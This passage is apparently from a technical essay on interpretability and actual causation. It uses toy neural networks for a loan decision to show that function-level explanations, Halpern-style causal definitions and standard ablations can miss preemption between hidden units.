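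Average effects can also point to the wrong cause. Urbaniak and colleagues describe another bank, which checks the credit of a random 20% of women and 90% of men and refuses anyone it hasn't checked. A woman with good credit has an 18% chance of a loan, and a woman with bad credit has none, so credit makes a difference of 0.18 for a woman. A man with bad credit has a 4.5% chance, because loan officers occasionally overlook a failed check, so gender makes a difference of only 0.045 for someone with Alice's record. By these figures, credit ranks above gender as the reason for Alice's refusal, though the bank never looks at the credit of four women in five. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures applicants' chances, and Alice asked what the bank did with her application.

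Some researchers require that explanations not depend on a network's implementation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this implementation invariance and make it one of two basic axioms for attribution methods, which score each input feature's contribution to an output. They argue that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, regardless of how the network is built. They also point out that training can produce different weights for the same function depending on where it starts, and that this should not affect the scores. For logical explanations, Gorji and Rubin similarly hold that a reason should not depend on how the function is written or on its values for impossible inputs.

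Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, follows a straight line from a baseline to the input and adds up the output's slope in each feature along the way. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) extends it to features that influence one another, and proves that the extension still satisfies the axiom when the causal graph and its mechanisms stay fixed and only the model varies. The graph links the input features, not the units inside the model, so a method called causal can still give identical results for two networks that work differently.

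DeepLIFT, an older attribution method, violates the axiom. It compares each unit's value on the input with its value on a reference input, and passes credit backwards through the layers in proportion to those changes. With (0,0) as the reference and (1,1) as the input, DeepLIFT gives *A* and *B* 1/2 each in the symmetric network, and gives *A* 1 and *B* 0 in the preempting network, as one would hope. The second result depends on setting the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, as software usually does.

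It would be rash to treat DeepLIFT as a test for preemption on that account. Sundararajan and colleagues give two other networks with equal outputs on all inputs:

- ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

At (3,1), with reference (0,0), DeepLIFT gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the network that subtracts 1 late, and 2 and −1 in the network that subtracts it early. Every ReLU in both networks is active on that input, so no unit has silenced another. The scores differ because the networks subtract the constant at different points. DeepLIFT's scores therefore depend on the implementation, but not only on whether one unit silences another, which is the part that matters here.

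### Causal definitions that treat the network as one node

It might seem that the remedy is to drop these scores and use a proper definition of actual cause. That works only if the causal model includes something inside the network. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, follow earlier work in modelling an image classifier with one variable per pixel and one output variable, whose equation is the whole network. They state what is now the usual definition, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. A set of variables *X*, with the values it actually had, is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

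- AC1: the variables in *X* really had those values, and the outcome really happened.
- AC2: there are other values for *X* that prevent the outcome while some set *W* of other variables stays frozen at its actual values. (*W* may be empty.)
- AC3: no proper subset of *X* satisfies AC2.

When *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Freezing is what gives the definition its power in stories like Suzy and Billy's.

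Freezing variables makes no difference in a model with only features and an output. Take a decision *f*(*x*) = *c* and a set *T* of features as the candidate cause. Freezing the output would preserve the decision, so the set *W* of frozen variables can usefully contain only features outside *T*. The features do not depend on one another, so those outside *T* keep their original values whether or not they are frozen. AC2 then requires only that changing features in *T* can change the decision, meaning that some input *y* agrees with *x* outside *T* and has *f*(*y*) ≠ *c*. AC3 adds that no proper subset of *T* can do so. These two conditions define a contrastive explanation, so the actual causes are exactly the contrastive explanations.

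Halpern also defines a sufficient cause, which must guarantee the outcome in every context and contain part of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prove that the second requirement is redundant when the features are independent and some input would have given a different outcome. Under those conditions, the definition of a sufficient cause reduces to that of an abductive explanation.

Under a sophisticated theory of causation, then, Alice's refusal has the same single cause, {gender, credit}, at both banks. Urbaniak and colleagues consider this answer when they extend the but-for test to sets of factors, but they reject it for the Old Boys' Club Bank. On that answer, either no single fact about Alice caused the refusal or both facts contributed equally, and neither reading fits a bank that never opened her credit file. The definition does distinguish the two networks once *h*₁ and *h*₂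 are variables in the model, so the problem is not the definition itself.

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result. Their tool, ReX, searches for a minimal set of pixels that restores the original classification when a fixed masking value replaces all the other pixels. They show that these sets are actual causes in a model that starts from the fully masked image, and their proof also uses the fact that *W* can be empty. They deliberately represent the entire network as a single node because many medical networks are proprietary and outsiders can't inspect the layers.

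The simplification also makes causes easier to check. Deciding whether a single yes-or-no variable is an actual cause is NP-complete in general, but Chockler and colleagues show that it takes only polynomial time in their flat models. Much of the usual difficulty lies in searching for a suitable *W*. Flat models make this search unnecessary, but the search could have uncovered preemption.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a case of preemption in images. Two pixels each have a power supply, but when the first pixel lights up it switches the second one off, and the classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit. With both supplies on, explanation tools would correctly cite the first pixel and leave out the second, because the preemption happened before the image reached the classifier. The second pixel is dark, so the input is (1,0) and the only abductive explanation is the first pixel.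 Alice's case is harder because her bad credit is still in the input, and the preemption happens afterwards.

### Fractional inputs

The two OR networks give the same output when *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, but can differ for values in between. For inputs between 0 and 1, the symmetric network computes the sum of *A* and *B* capped at 1, and the preempting network computes the larger of the two. At (0.3, 0.3), both hidden units of the symmetric network are 0.3, so it outputs 0.6. In the preempting network, *h*₁ is 0.3 and *h*₂ is 0, so it outputs 0.3.

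The proposition therefore applies to this pair only on the domain of 0s and 1s. If features may take any value from 0 to 1 and an output of at least 0.5 means refusal, the networks make opposite decisions at (0.3, 0.3). Their explanations at (1,1) still match, because in both networks *A* = 1 alone guarantees refusal, and so does *B* = 1. Computing the same function is thus sufficient for two networks to have the same explanations, but not necessary.

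Could the fractional inputs then reveal which network has the preemption? For this pair they could, if one knew beforehand that these were the only two candidates. But the outputs only distinguish a capped sum from a maximum, and a network can compute a maximum without any preemption. Compare

- the cascade network, *A* + ReLU(*B* − *A*)
- the balanced network, ½[ReLU(*A* + *B*) + ReLU(*A* − *B*) + ReLU(*B* − *A*)]

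Both networks compute max(*A*, *B*) on all non-negative inputs. The cascade network adds to *A* only the amount by which *B* exceeds it, so the output is *A* + (*B* − *A*) = *B* when *B* is larger and *A* otherwise. In the balanced network, the last two terms add up to the distance between *A* and *B*, and half the sum of two numbers plus half the distance between them is the larger number. At (0.2, 0.7), the cascade network computes 0.2 + 0.5 and the balanced network computes ½(0.9 + 0 + 0.5), which both equal 0.7.

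The cascade network is the preempting network without its cap. At (1,1), *A* reduces *B*'s unit to zero. The balanced network treats its two inputs identically, since swapping *A* and *B* only swaps its last two units, so no sensible causal test could credit one input and not the other at (1,1). The two networks agree on all non-negative inputs, including every mixture of 0s and 1s. Anything computed from the function on those inputs is therefore the same for both, even though *A* preempts *B* only in the cascade network.

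Integrated gradients seems to be an exception when its straight path runs along *A* = *B*, where max(*A*, *B*) has a corner and no slope. On the path from (0,0) to (1,1), ordinary software gives *A* and *B* scores of 1 and 0 in the cascade network and 1/2 each in the balanced one. The scores differ because the software takes ReLU's slope at zero to be 0, and the effect of that choice depends on how the formula is written. Sundararajan and colleagues' argument for invariance assumes that the slopes exist, so it does not cover this path. Moving the input slightly takes the path off the corner, and the scores are then the same in both networks, with all the credit going to *A* at (1, 0.99) and to *B* at (0.99, 1).

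The cascade and balanced networks agree on a very large domain, but not on every input. At (−1, −1), the cascade network gives −1 and the balanced network gives 0.

### Whether the function is enough

A sceptic could accept all this and still ask why anyone should care which clerk opened which file if two banks give every applicant the same answer.

The sceptic is right for several purposes, including recourse, which is what an applicant can do to get a different decision. Bob should improve his credit, whichever bank he uses. Alice would gain nothing by improving hers. This follows from *f* alone, and learning that the Thorough Bank had read her file would not change it.

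Explanations that depend only on the function are also enough to certify a fixed model on a fixed domain. For both banks, the abductive explanation {gender} proves that the bank refuses every woman, whatever her credit, which is what a regulator checking for discrimination needs to know. Describing the hidden units would add nothing to this proof. It would also be a nuisance if the regulator's findings changed whenever a bank retrained its network and got different weights for the same function. This worry motivates the axiom of implementation invariance.

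But the sceptic's argument assumes that the inputs stay inside the domain and that nobody alters the system. Suppose an applicant is a woman whose credit record is missing. The Old Boys' Club Bank refuses her without noticing that the record is missing. The Thorough Bank looks for the record, doesn't find it, and has to do something that its rule does not cover. Or suppose a bank replaces its yes-or-no data with estimated probabilities, and an applicant's inputs are (0.3, 0.3). With a cutoff of 0.5, the symmetric network refuses and the preempting network approves, a difference the bank could not have predicted from explanations computed on 0s and 1s.

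Geiger and colleagues make a similar distinction. When the aim is to explain one precisely defined mapping from inputs to outputs, they see little reason to demand more than an accurate causal account of how the network produces it. They suggest that such an account can still seem incomplete because we want explanations that generalise. In their example of two circuits that compare pairs of inputs, an internal variable might represent sameness only within a limited domain, and we learn this by asking what happens outside that domain.

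Alterations are the more serious problem, because people often ask for an explanation in order to fix something. Suppose a court orders both banks to stop refusing women, and each bank deletes the condition "the applicant is a man" from the line that grants the loan. The change works as intended at the Thorough Bank, where women with good credit now get loans and Alice, who has bad credit, does not. The Old Boys' Club Bank still checks only men's credit, so it now lends to every woman who applies, including Alice. Before the court order, the two banks gave the same answer to every applicant and had the same explanations for every refusal.

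## Testing for actual causes inside the network

Under Halpern's definition of actual cause, the two banks' refusals had the same cause because the causal model had no variables between the applicant's features and the decision. The two OR networks have hidden units there, and anyone with the weights can add these units to the model. The two refusals then have different causes under Halpern's definition and most rival definitions.

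### Halpern's definition with the hidden units included

The definition comes from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015). AC2, the most important of its three conditions, requires that changing the candidate cause *X* would prevent the outcome while some set *W* of other variables, possibly empty, is held at its actual values. Halpern allows only actual values because people who blame Suzy point to the fact that her stone hit the bottle and Billy's did not. AC3, the minimality condition, excludes causes with irrelevant parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

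For the OR networks, the variables are *A*, *B*, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *o*, where *A* and *B* simply copy the applicant's record. On the input (1,1), *h*₁ and *o* are 1 in both networks, while *h*₂ is 1 in the symmetric network and 0 in the preempting one. These are the checks that matter:

| Change | Frozen | *o*, symmetric | *o*, preempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* to 0 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| *A* to 0 | *h*₂ | 1 | **0** |
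| *B* to 0 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| *B* to 0 | *h*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* to 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the preempting network, setting *A* to 0 while holding *h*₂ at 0 puts both hidden units at 0, and the output falls. So *A* = 1 is a cause by itself. Setting *B* to 0 does not change the output, whether we freeze *h*₁ or recompute it, because *h*₁ depends only on *A* and stays at 1, which is enough for a refusal.

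*B* is not part of a larger cause either. Any set of inputs and hidden units whose change prevents the refusal must include *A* or *h*₁, because *h*₁ has to drop to 0. Each of these is already a cause alone when *h*₂ is held at 0, so adding *B* to it violates AC3.

In the symmetric network, neither input passes the test alone. Setting *A* to 0 leaves *h*₂ at 1, so freezing *h*₂ there changes nothing. The same goes for *B* and *h*₁. Changing both inputs does prevent the refusal, so {*A*, *B*} is a joint cause. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause" and remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only a part under this definition. The relevant question is therefore whether *B* is part of any cause, which it is in the symmetric network but not in the preempting one.

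Halpern reaches the same pair of verdicts about a forest fire. If lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start the fire, they are a joint cause. If the model instead has a variable for "match dropped and no lightning", which is 0 when both occur, the lightning is the only cause. If the fire needs both, each is a cause by itself. Under earlier forms of the definition, the lightning and the match were separate causes whether the fire needed only one or both.

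### The 2005 version

Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition, in *Causes and Explanations*, lets *W* take values that it never had. One may ask what would have happened if Billy had not thrown, for instance, although he did. That freedom makes it easy to turn anything into a cause, so AC2 needs a second half. The variables are split into two groups, *W* and *Z*, with the candidate *X* in *Z*:

- (a) Some other values for *X*, together with some chosen values for *W*, prevent the outcome.
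- (b) With *X* back at its actual values, the outcome still occurs when any of the variables in *W* take their chosen values and any of those in *Z* take their actual ones.

The first "any" in part (b) was added in 2005 to fix a flaw in the 2001 version. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. The 2001 version checked only the case where all of *W* took its chosen values. If those values have the second man shooting and the third not, the prisoner dies only if the first man loaded the gun, so the loading counted as a cause. The 2005 version also checks the case where the third man doesn't shoot and the second, as actually happened, doesn't either. The prisoner then lives even if the gun is loaded, so the loading doesn't count as a cause.

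In the symmetric network, *A* passes the test when *B* is set to 0. The output then depends on *A*, and when *A* is 1, *h*₁ is 1, which guarantees the refusal. *B* passes by the same argument with the inputs swapped. So each counts as a cause on its own, whereas under the 2015 version they form one joint cause.

In the preempting network, *A* passes with *h*₂ frozen at 0, as before, but *B* fails for every choice of *W*. Changing *B* can prevent the refusal only if *h*₁ and *h*₂ both end up at 0. Part (b) then restores *B* to 1 but also lets us hold *h*₂ at 0, which is its chosen value if it is in *W* and its actual value if it is in *Z*. Both hidden units are then 0, so the output is 0 and *B* = 1 has not brought about the refusal.

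The two versions were bound to agree to some extent, because Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is also a cause under the 2005 definition. The 2015 definition can therefore be stricter than the 2005 one but not looser.

The older approach also has a graded form, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which Urbaniak and colleagues describe. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. In the symmetric network, *B* must change before the outcome depends on *A*, and vice versa, so *k* is 1 and each input gets 1/2. In the preempting network, holding *h*₂ at its actual value is enough to make the outcome depend on *A*, so *k* is 0 and *A* gets 1, while *B* gets 0. Shapley values computed from the function were 1/2 for each input in both networks.

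### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars have a different test, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), which Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré described and Richard Wright developed. Under this test, a factor is a cause if some set of conditions that actually held was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without that factor.

The result of the NESS test depends on what "sufficient" means. If it means the same as it did for abductive explanations, that the set guarantees the output whatever the other features are, then a feature passes the test exactly when it belongs to some abductive explanation. Removing a feature from an abductive explanation leaves an insufficient set, because abductive explanations are minimal. Conversely, if a sufficient set becomes insufficient without a feature, every minimal sufficient subset of it must contain that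 feature, since otherwise the set would still be sufficient without it. At (1,1), the abductive explanations are {*A*} and {*B*} in both networks, so both inputs pass in both, and the test cannot distinguish preemption from symmetric overdetermination either.

Wright defines sufficiency more strictly. Conditions are causally sufficient for an outcome only if it follows from them through a sequence of causal laws, each of which had all its conditions met on this occasion. Logical entailment alone is not enough. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) formalizes this by treating each variable's structural equation as the laws that govern it. One condition directly causes another if, according to the second's equation, the first is a necessary element of a set of conditions that held and were sufficient for the second. A condition is a cause of the outcome if a chain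 of direct causes leads from it to the outcome.

In the symmetric network, *B* = 1 guarantees *h*₂ = 1, and *h*₂ = 1 guarantees *o* = 1. Neither value would be guaranteed without its respective condition, so the chain from *B* to the refusal is complete. *A* has its own chain through *h*₁.

In the preempting network, *A*'s chain is the same, but neither link in *B*'s chain holds. The value *h*₂ = 0 does not help bring about *o* = 1, because a set containing it is sufficient only if it also contains *h*₁ = 1, which is sufficient by itself. *B* = 1 does not bring about *h*₂ = 0 either, because *h*₁ = 1 guarantees that value whatever the applicant's credit.

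*B* = 1 looked sufficient because it guarantees a refusal in the preempting network, but it does so through *h*₂ if *A* is 0 and through *h*₁ if *A* is 1. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares several senses of sufficiency. The loosest requires only that the outcome follow in all contexts when the candidate is set and every other variable is left alone. For a network whose contexts are its inputs, this is the abductive sense. A stricter sense requires the candidate to guarantee the outcome through a set of intermediate variables whose values it fixes. *B* = 1 meets only the loosest sense in the preempting network, since it fixes the value of neither hidden unit. In the symmetric network it also meets the stricter one, because it fixes *h*₂.

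In 2008, Halpern had proposed another repair, which requires a set to be strongly sufficient, meaning that it stays sufficient when one adds any further facts about the actual run. In the preempting network, *h*₂ = 0 is such a fact, and *B* = 1 together with *h*₂ = 0 does not guarantee a refusal, because an applicant with *A* = 0 would get the loan. So *B* does not count as a cause, and the verdicts match the others.

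Beckers rejects this version because of a case in which a supervisor shoots if and only if a trainee assassin doesn't. If the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots, the victim would not have died but for her shot, yet Halpern's 2008 test does not count it as a cause. The victim dies in every context, so the empty set is already sufficient for the death and no event can be a necessary part of a sufficient set. The objection looks decisive against the test as a general theory, but it does not apply to the OR networks, because they approve an applicant at (0,0).

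### What chains of causes let in

Following chains can give implausible results. Walkingshaw and Erwig illustrate this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, so simply following the links implies that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Their software avoids this by letting the user mark events where the tracing stops.

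The preempting network has a milder case of the same problem at (0,1), which is Bob's application. Because *A* = 0, *h*₁ doesn't fire, which lets *h*₂ fire and produce the refusal. Under the chain version of NESS, Bob's being a man is therefore a cause of his refusal, alongside his bad credit. Walkingshaw and Erwig's software returns the corresponding answer for the private who charges on the major's order, listing both the major's order and the general's silence as causes. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only Bob's bad credit is a cause, because changing *A* to 1 leaves the output at 1 no matter which other variables are held at their actual values.

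The chain version has some support in Bob's case. The bank did open his file because he was a man, and Urbaniak and colleagues, in their noisy version of the bank, require a good method to give his gender some responsibility, though less than his credit. But the chain version does not rank his gender and his credit, and the boulder example suggests that being a link in the chain is sometimes a poor reason to call something a cause.

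Beckers adds a condition to deal with this. A factor must cause the outcome along some path, and at least one alternative value would not have caused it along that path or any part of it. At (1,1) in the preempting network, *A* = 1 works through *h*₁ alone. *A* = 0 would also have led to a refusal, but only through both *h*₁ and *h*₂, so *A* = 1 affected how the refusal came about and counts as a cause. At (0,1), *A* = 0 works through both *h*₁ and *h*₂. *A* = 1 would have worked through *h*₁, which is part of that path, so Bob's gender no longer counts as a cause. The boulder fails for the same reason, because without it the hiker survives by a more direct route.

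Under an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens, a value was not a cause if the alternative value would also have caused the outcome, by any path. Alice's gender therefore did not cause her refusal at the Old Boys' Club Bank, since a man with her credit would have been refused too. Beckers and Vennekens defended such verdicts on probabilistic grounds, but Beckers now treats them as a defect. That seems right, because a definition under which neither input of a preempting network is a cause is little use for detecting preemption.

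### Same equations, different judgements

Halpern raised a deeper difficulty in the 2008 paper. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this decision, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. If "no poison" and "antidote" are each coded as 1, survival is the OR of two inputs that are both 1, and neither blocks the other. The antidote is a cause of the survival under the 2005 definition and part of a cause under the 2015 definition, but most people say it had nothing to do with the survival.

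Any definition that uses only the equations must give the same verdict on the useless antidote and the arsonist's match, because the two stories have the same equations. Explanations have a similar limitation one level up, where they are computed from the function alone and so are identical for any two networks that share it.

Preemption also has a double of this kind. In Halpern's example, a bodyguard puts in an antidote, and an assassin then adds poison only to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and there is no poison exactly when there is no antidote. The trainee and the supervisor have the same equations, with the trainee's shot in place of "antidote" and the supervisor's shot in place of "no poison". Yet people readily say that the trainee's shot killed the victim, but not that the antidote saved anyone.

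Halpern responds by ranking scenarios by how normal they are. A witness, the changed scenario that shows something to be a cause, is ignored if it is less normal than what actually happened. Coffee with poison and no antidote is less normal than what happened, so the bodyguard does not count as a cause.

That remedy is risky for networks. The witness that makes *A* a cause in the preempting network has *A* = 0, *B* = 1 and *h*₂ = 0, a combination that no input produces. An analyst who ranks unreachable states as abnormal would reject this witness and no longer count *A* as a cause. The weights don't specify which activations are normal, so the analyst has to choose a ranking, and the answer depends on that choice. The plain definition seems safer for the narrower job of telling the two networks apart, because their equations already differ.

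### Jane, Julie and the other options

Dyrkolbotn makes a different objection to the 2015 definition, that a factor's status can depend on what somebody else might have done. For example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and he dies.

Suppose that Julie could have given either half a dose or a whole one. Halving her dose would not save Bob, because Jane's half makes up the rest, and removing Jane's dose would not save him either. Doing both would, so the two women are a joint cause. Now suppose that Julie could also have given nothing, but both women actually gave the same doses as before. Without Julie's dose, Bob would have survived Jane's half dose, so Julie is a cause by herself and AC3 excludes Jane.

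If Mary and Mia replace Julie and give 99% of a dose each, Jane is part of a cause again, although her share of the total has shrunk. Removing any one person's poison leaves enough to kill, but removing any two people's doesn't.

The 2005 definition handles Jane better when Julie has all three options, but it has a similar weakness. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the 2005 definition, the smaller one is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if the larger one's only options were 0 and 100. Halpern admits that the right answer isn't clear and suggests using degrees of blame.

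An ordinary neural unit uses the same arithmetic, adding its inputs and comparing the total with a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the unit receives 0.5 from one source and 1 from another, whether the weaker source counts as a cause depends on how far the analyst allows the stronger one to drop. The OR networks avoid this problem only because each of their inputs has just one alternative value.

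Dyrkolbotn blames AC3, the minimality condition, which excludes Jane as a cause without any evidence that something stopped her poison from working. Dyrkolbotn proposes replacing it with a principle of presumption. A factor that would have made the difference, had some of the known causes been otherwise, counts as a cause unless there is independent evidence that something blocked it. That evidence must be the actual value of a variable that is not a cause of the outcome. Otherwise, two overdetermining causes could each serve as evidence that the other had been blocked.

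On the OR networks, the principle agrees with Halpern. Alice's credit would have decided her application if she had been a man, so it is presumptively a cause. The presumption fails in the preempting network because her bad credit would get her refused only if *h*₂ were 1, whereas *h*₂ was 0, and *h*₂ = 0 is not a cause of the refusal. The symmetric network has no such variable, so her credit is a cause there. Jane's case has none either, so she remains a cause.

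The principle is useful even for someone who keeps Halpern's definition. A claim that one input preempted another should identify the unit that became inactive. If the only argument for preemption is that one input was larger, the two inputs may have made a large contribution and a small one, with neither blocked.

### Why late preemption needs timing

In the stone story where both children throw and Suzy's stone arrives first, Halpern adds a variable for each stone that records whether it hits the intact bottle. Suzy's stone hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's hasn't hit. With "Billy hits" held fixed at 0, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Her hit corresponds to *h*₁ and his to *h*₂, so the calculation is the same as for the preempting network.

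The extra variables record the order in which the stones arrive. Billy's aim was good, and his stone failed only because it arrived late. Without these variables, nothing in the model distinguishes the two stones.

A poisoning case shows how specific the variable has to be. Paula poisons Victoria's tea, and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright replied that the poison would be a cause only if Victoria was alive when it took effect. In 2008, Halpern objected that this does not fix the simple NESS test. Drinking the poisoned tea is sufficient for Victoria's death either way, since she dies of the poison or is already dead. It helps to add a variable for whether Victoria was alive until the moment the poison would have killed her and died then. Its actual value is 0, because Sharon had already shot her. When that fact is combined with Paula's act,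 death no longer follows, so the poisoning is not strongly sufficient for it.

One can also give the bottle a separate variable for each moment, but Halpern notes that this changes nothing essential. The OR networks don't need time-indexed variables because each unit computes its value once, in a fixed order. The weight *w* alone determines whether *h*₁ switches off *h*₂. A recurrent network recomputes the same units at each step, so its causal model needs one variable per unit per step.

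### The cost of an exact search

The OR networks were easy to check by hand because they have few combinations to test. In a test of this kind, the analyst can change each variable, freeze it, or let it recompute, so *n* yes-or-no variables give about 3ⁿ combinations of a candidate cause and a frozen set. Two inputs and two hidden units give 65, excluding the combinations that change nothing.

The 2015 definition is nevertheless computationally easier to check than its predecessors. Given a proposed frozen set and change, one run of the model shows whether the outcome disappears, so AC2 is in NP. Under the 2005 definition, even a correct proposal is hard to confirm, because part (b) requires the outcome to survive every selection from *W* and *Z*. Halpern shows that the 2015 definition places the problem of deciding actual causes one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy. Every known method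 still takes exponential time in the worst case.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) shortens the search by testing many frozen sets at once. The method marks the variables outside the candidate cause as undecided, meaning either frozen or recomputed, and gives each an interval that covers both possibilities. It then pushes the intervals through the causal model and the neural network to get bounds on the output. If the whole output range keeps the original decision, none of the frozen sets covered by the intervals can reverse it, so the method discards them all. If the whole range reverses the decision, the method has found a witness. Otherwise, it picks one undecided variable and repeats the test twice, once with that variable frozen and once with it recomputed.

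The preempting network shows why this helps, provided the causal model includes *h*₁ and *h*₂. If the candidate change is *B* = 0, *A* and *h*₁ are 1 whether frozen or recomputed, so the output is exactly 1 and a single calculation rules out every frozen set. If the change is *A* = 0, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each range from 0 to 1, and the bounds are inconclusive. Recomputing *h*₁ changes it to 0 and freezing *h*₂ keeps it at 0, so the refusal disappears.

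The method tries small candidate sets first and skips any that contain a cause already found, which guarantees that it returns all the minimal causes. It found them in at most 180 seconds per case on models of up to 28 variables (3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations). At 30 variables it finished about two-thirds of the cases. In 68.7% of instances there was more than one minimal cause, so a tool that stops at the first would often miss others.

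However, Strobel and colleagues do not put hidden units in the model. Their causal equations connect the input features, as when high expenses and a modest income produce a negative cash flow, and the network is a single function applied at the end. This model is useful for their purpose. In a case study on the US food-assistance programme SNAP, ignoring the links between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious under their model. But this method also gives the same causes for any two networks that compute the same function, so it can find preemption among an applicant's circumstances but will miss it inside the network. Nothing in the algorithm rules out adding yes-or-no hidden units, though 28 variables would cover only a small part of a network with thousands.

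### Sampling instead of searching

Halpern's definition requires some frozen set under which the outcome depends on the candidate. Instead of searching exhaustively for one, Urbaniak and colleagues use a method called probabilistic causal impact. It draws candidates, frozen sets and alternative values at random from distributions the analyst chooses, and scores each candidate by how often the outcome depends on it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

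The method was tested on an artificial model that contained ordinary causes, overdetermination, preemption and an irrelevant variable. The scores matched the expected verdicts on all ten checks. Given an hour on cheap hardware, exact enumeration ran out of time at 17 variables. Sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the test, and still attributed causes correctly 85% of the time at 89 variables.

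The preempting network shows how sampling can go wrong. Suppose the candidate is *A*, and a coin toss decides whether to freeze each of the other variables, *B*, *h*₁ and *h*₂. Changing *A* removes the refusal only if *h*₂ is frozen and *h*₁ isn't, since a frozen *h*₁ would keep the refusal in place. That combination comes up in a quarter of the draws, so a few dozen draws will find it. Changing *B* never removes the refusal. In the symmetric network, changing either input alone doesn't remove it, so the sampler also has to try changing both together.

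Suppose *A* silences 20 backup units instead of one, and each could have produced the refusal. For *A* to score above zero, some draw must keep all 20 frozen at 0 while leaving *h*₁ free. If coin tosses decide which units are frozen, this happens about once in two million draws. *A* is as much the cause as before, but a run of ten thousand samples would almost certainly give it a score of zero. Even the exact average would be so small that it could be mistaken for noise.

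Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge both dangers, and say that in the worst case sampling can take as much computation as enumeration. Sampling did much better in their benchmark because adding variables to a successful frozen set never made it fail, so they could restrict the search to small sets with little loss. The preempting network lacks that property, because freezing *h*₂ works but freezing *h*₁ and *h*₂ together doesn't. With 20 backups, a limit of ten frozen variables would exclude every set that reveals the cause, regardless of the number of samples.

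## Which ablations separate the two patterns

Halpern's definition gives the right causes in both OR networks once the model includes the hidden units. Applying it to a trained network requires running the network, changing chosen units and recording what happens. Interpretability researchers already do something similar, called ablation. They replace a component's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, and check whether the output changes. The usual form of ablation gives the same results for both OR networks.

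### Five ablations of Alice's refusal

On Alice's input, (1,1), both networks output 1. This table shows the output and the final value of *h*₂ after each of five ablations.

| Ablation at (1,1) | *h*₂, symmetric | *h*₂, preempting | *o*, symmetric | *o*, preempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| zero *h*₁, recompute *h*₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| zero *h*₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| zero both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
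| zero *h*₁, freeze *h*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| cut only the connection from *h*₁ to *o* | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

Freezing *h*₂ separates the networks, and so does cutting the one connection. These two ablations have the same effect here because both keep *h*₂ from responding to the loss of *h*₁. Zeroing units and letting the rest recompute does not separate the networks.

In the preempting network, zeroing *h*₁ removes the 1 it adds to the sum, but it also stops *h*₁ from inhibiting *h*₂, which then adds a 1 instead. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) distinguishes a component's total effect, measured by changing the component itself, from its direct effect, measured by changing only what it sends along one connection. At (1,1), the total effect of *h*₁ on the output is 0 in both networks. Its direct effect is 1 in the preempting network and 0 in the symmetric one, where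 *h*₂ keeps the sum at its cap.

Setting *h*₁, *h*₂ or both to fixed values between 0 and 1, instead of to zero, doesn't separate the networks on any of the four inputs if later units recompute and we look only at the output. If we set *h*₁ to *v* and let *h*₂ recompute, the output is *v* + *B*, capped at 1, in the symmetric network and the larger of *v* and *B* in the preempting one. Both outputs equal *v* when *B* is 0 and 1 when *B* is 1. If we set *h*₂ or both units, the weight *w* no longer matters, so the outputs are again equal.

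Averages are a partial exception, because they depend on the network. Over the four inputs, *h*₁ averages 0.5 in both networks, while *h*₂ averages 0.5 in the symmetric network and 0.25 in the preempting one. Replacing both units with their averages gives outputs of 1 and 0.75, respectively. This separates the networks, but only because computing the average of *h*₂ requires reading it. The result is also misleading, since the symmetric network still outputs a full-strength refusal for Alice when neither unit carries any information about her.

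### Reading the silent unit

We can tell these two networks apart without an ablation by reading *h*₂, which on (1,1) is 1 in the symmetric network and 0 in the preempting one. This works because we already know from the equations what *h*₂ responds to and what takes it as input. In a network with thousands of units, we usually know neither.

If zeroing a unit has no effect, the unit may be a dormant backup or simply irrelevant. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the preempting network that always outputs 0 and feeds the sum just as *h*₂ does. On (1,1), this dead unit and *h*₂ have the same activation, the output has the same slope with respect to each, and zeroing either leaves the output unchanged. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant unit on all three measurements, so no score based on them can reliably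 distinguish the two.

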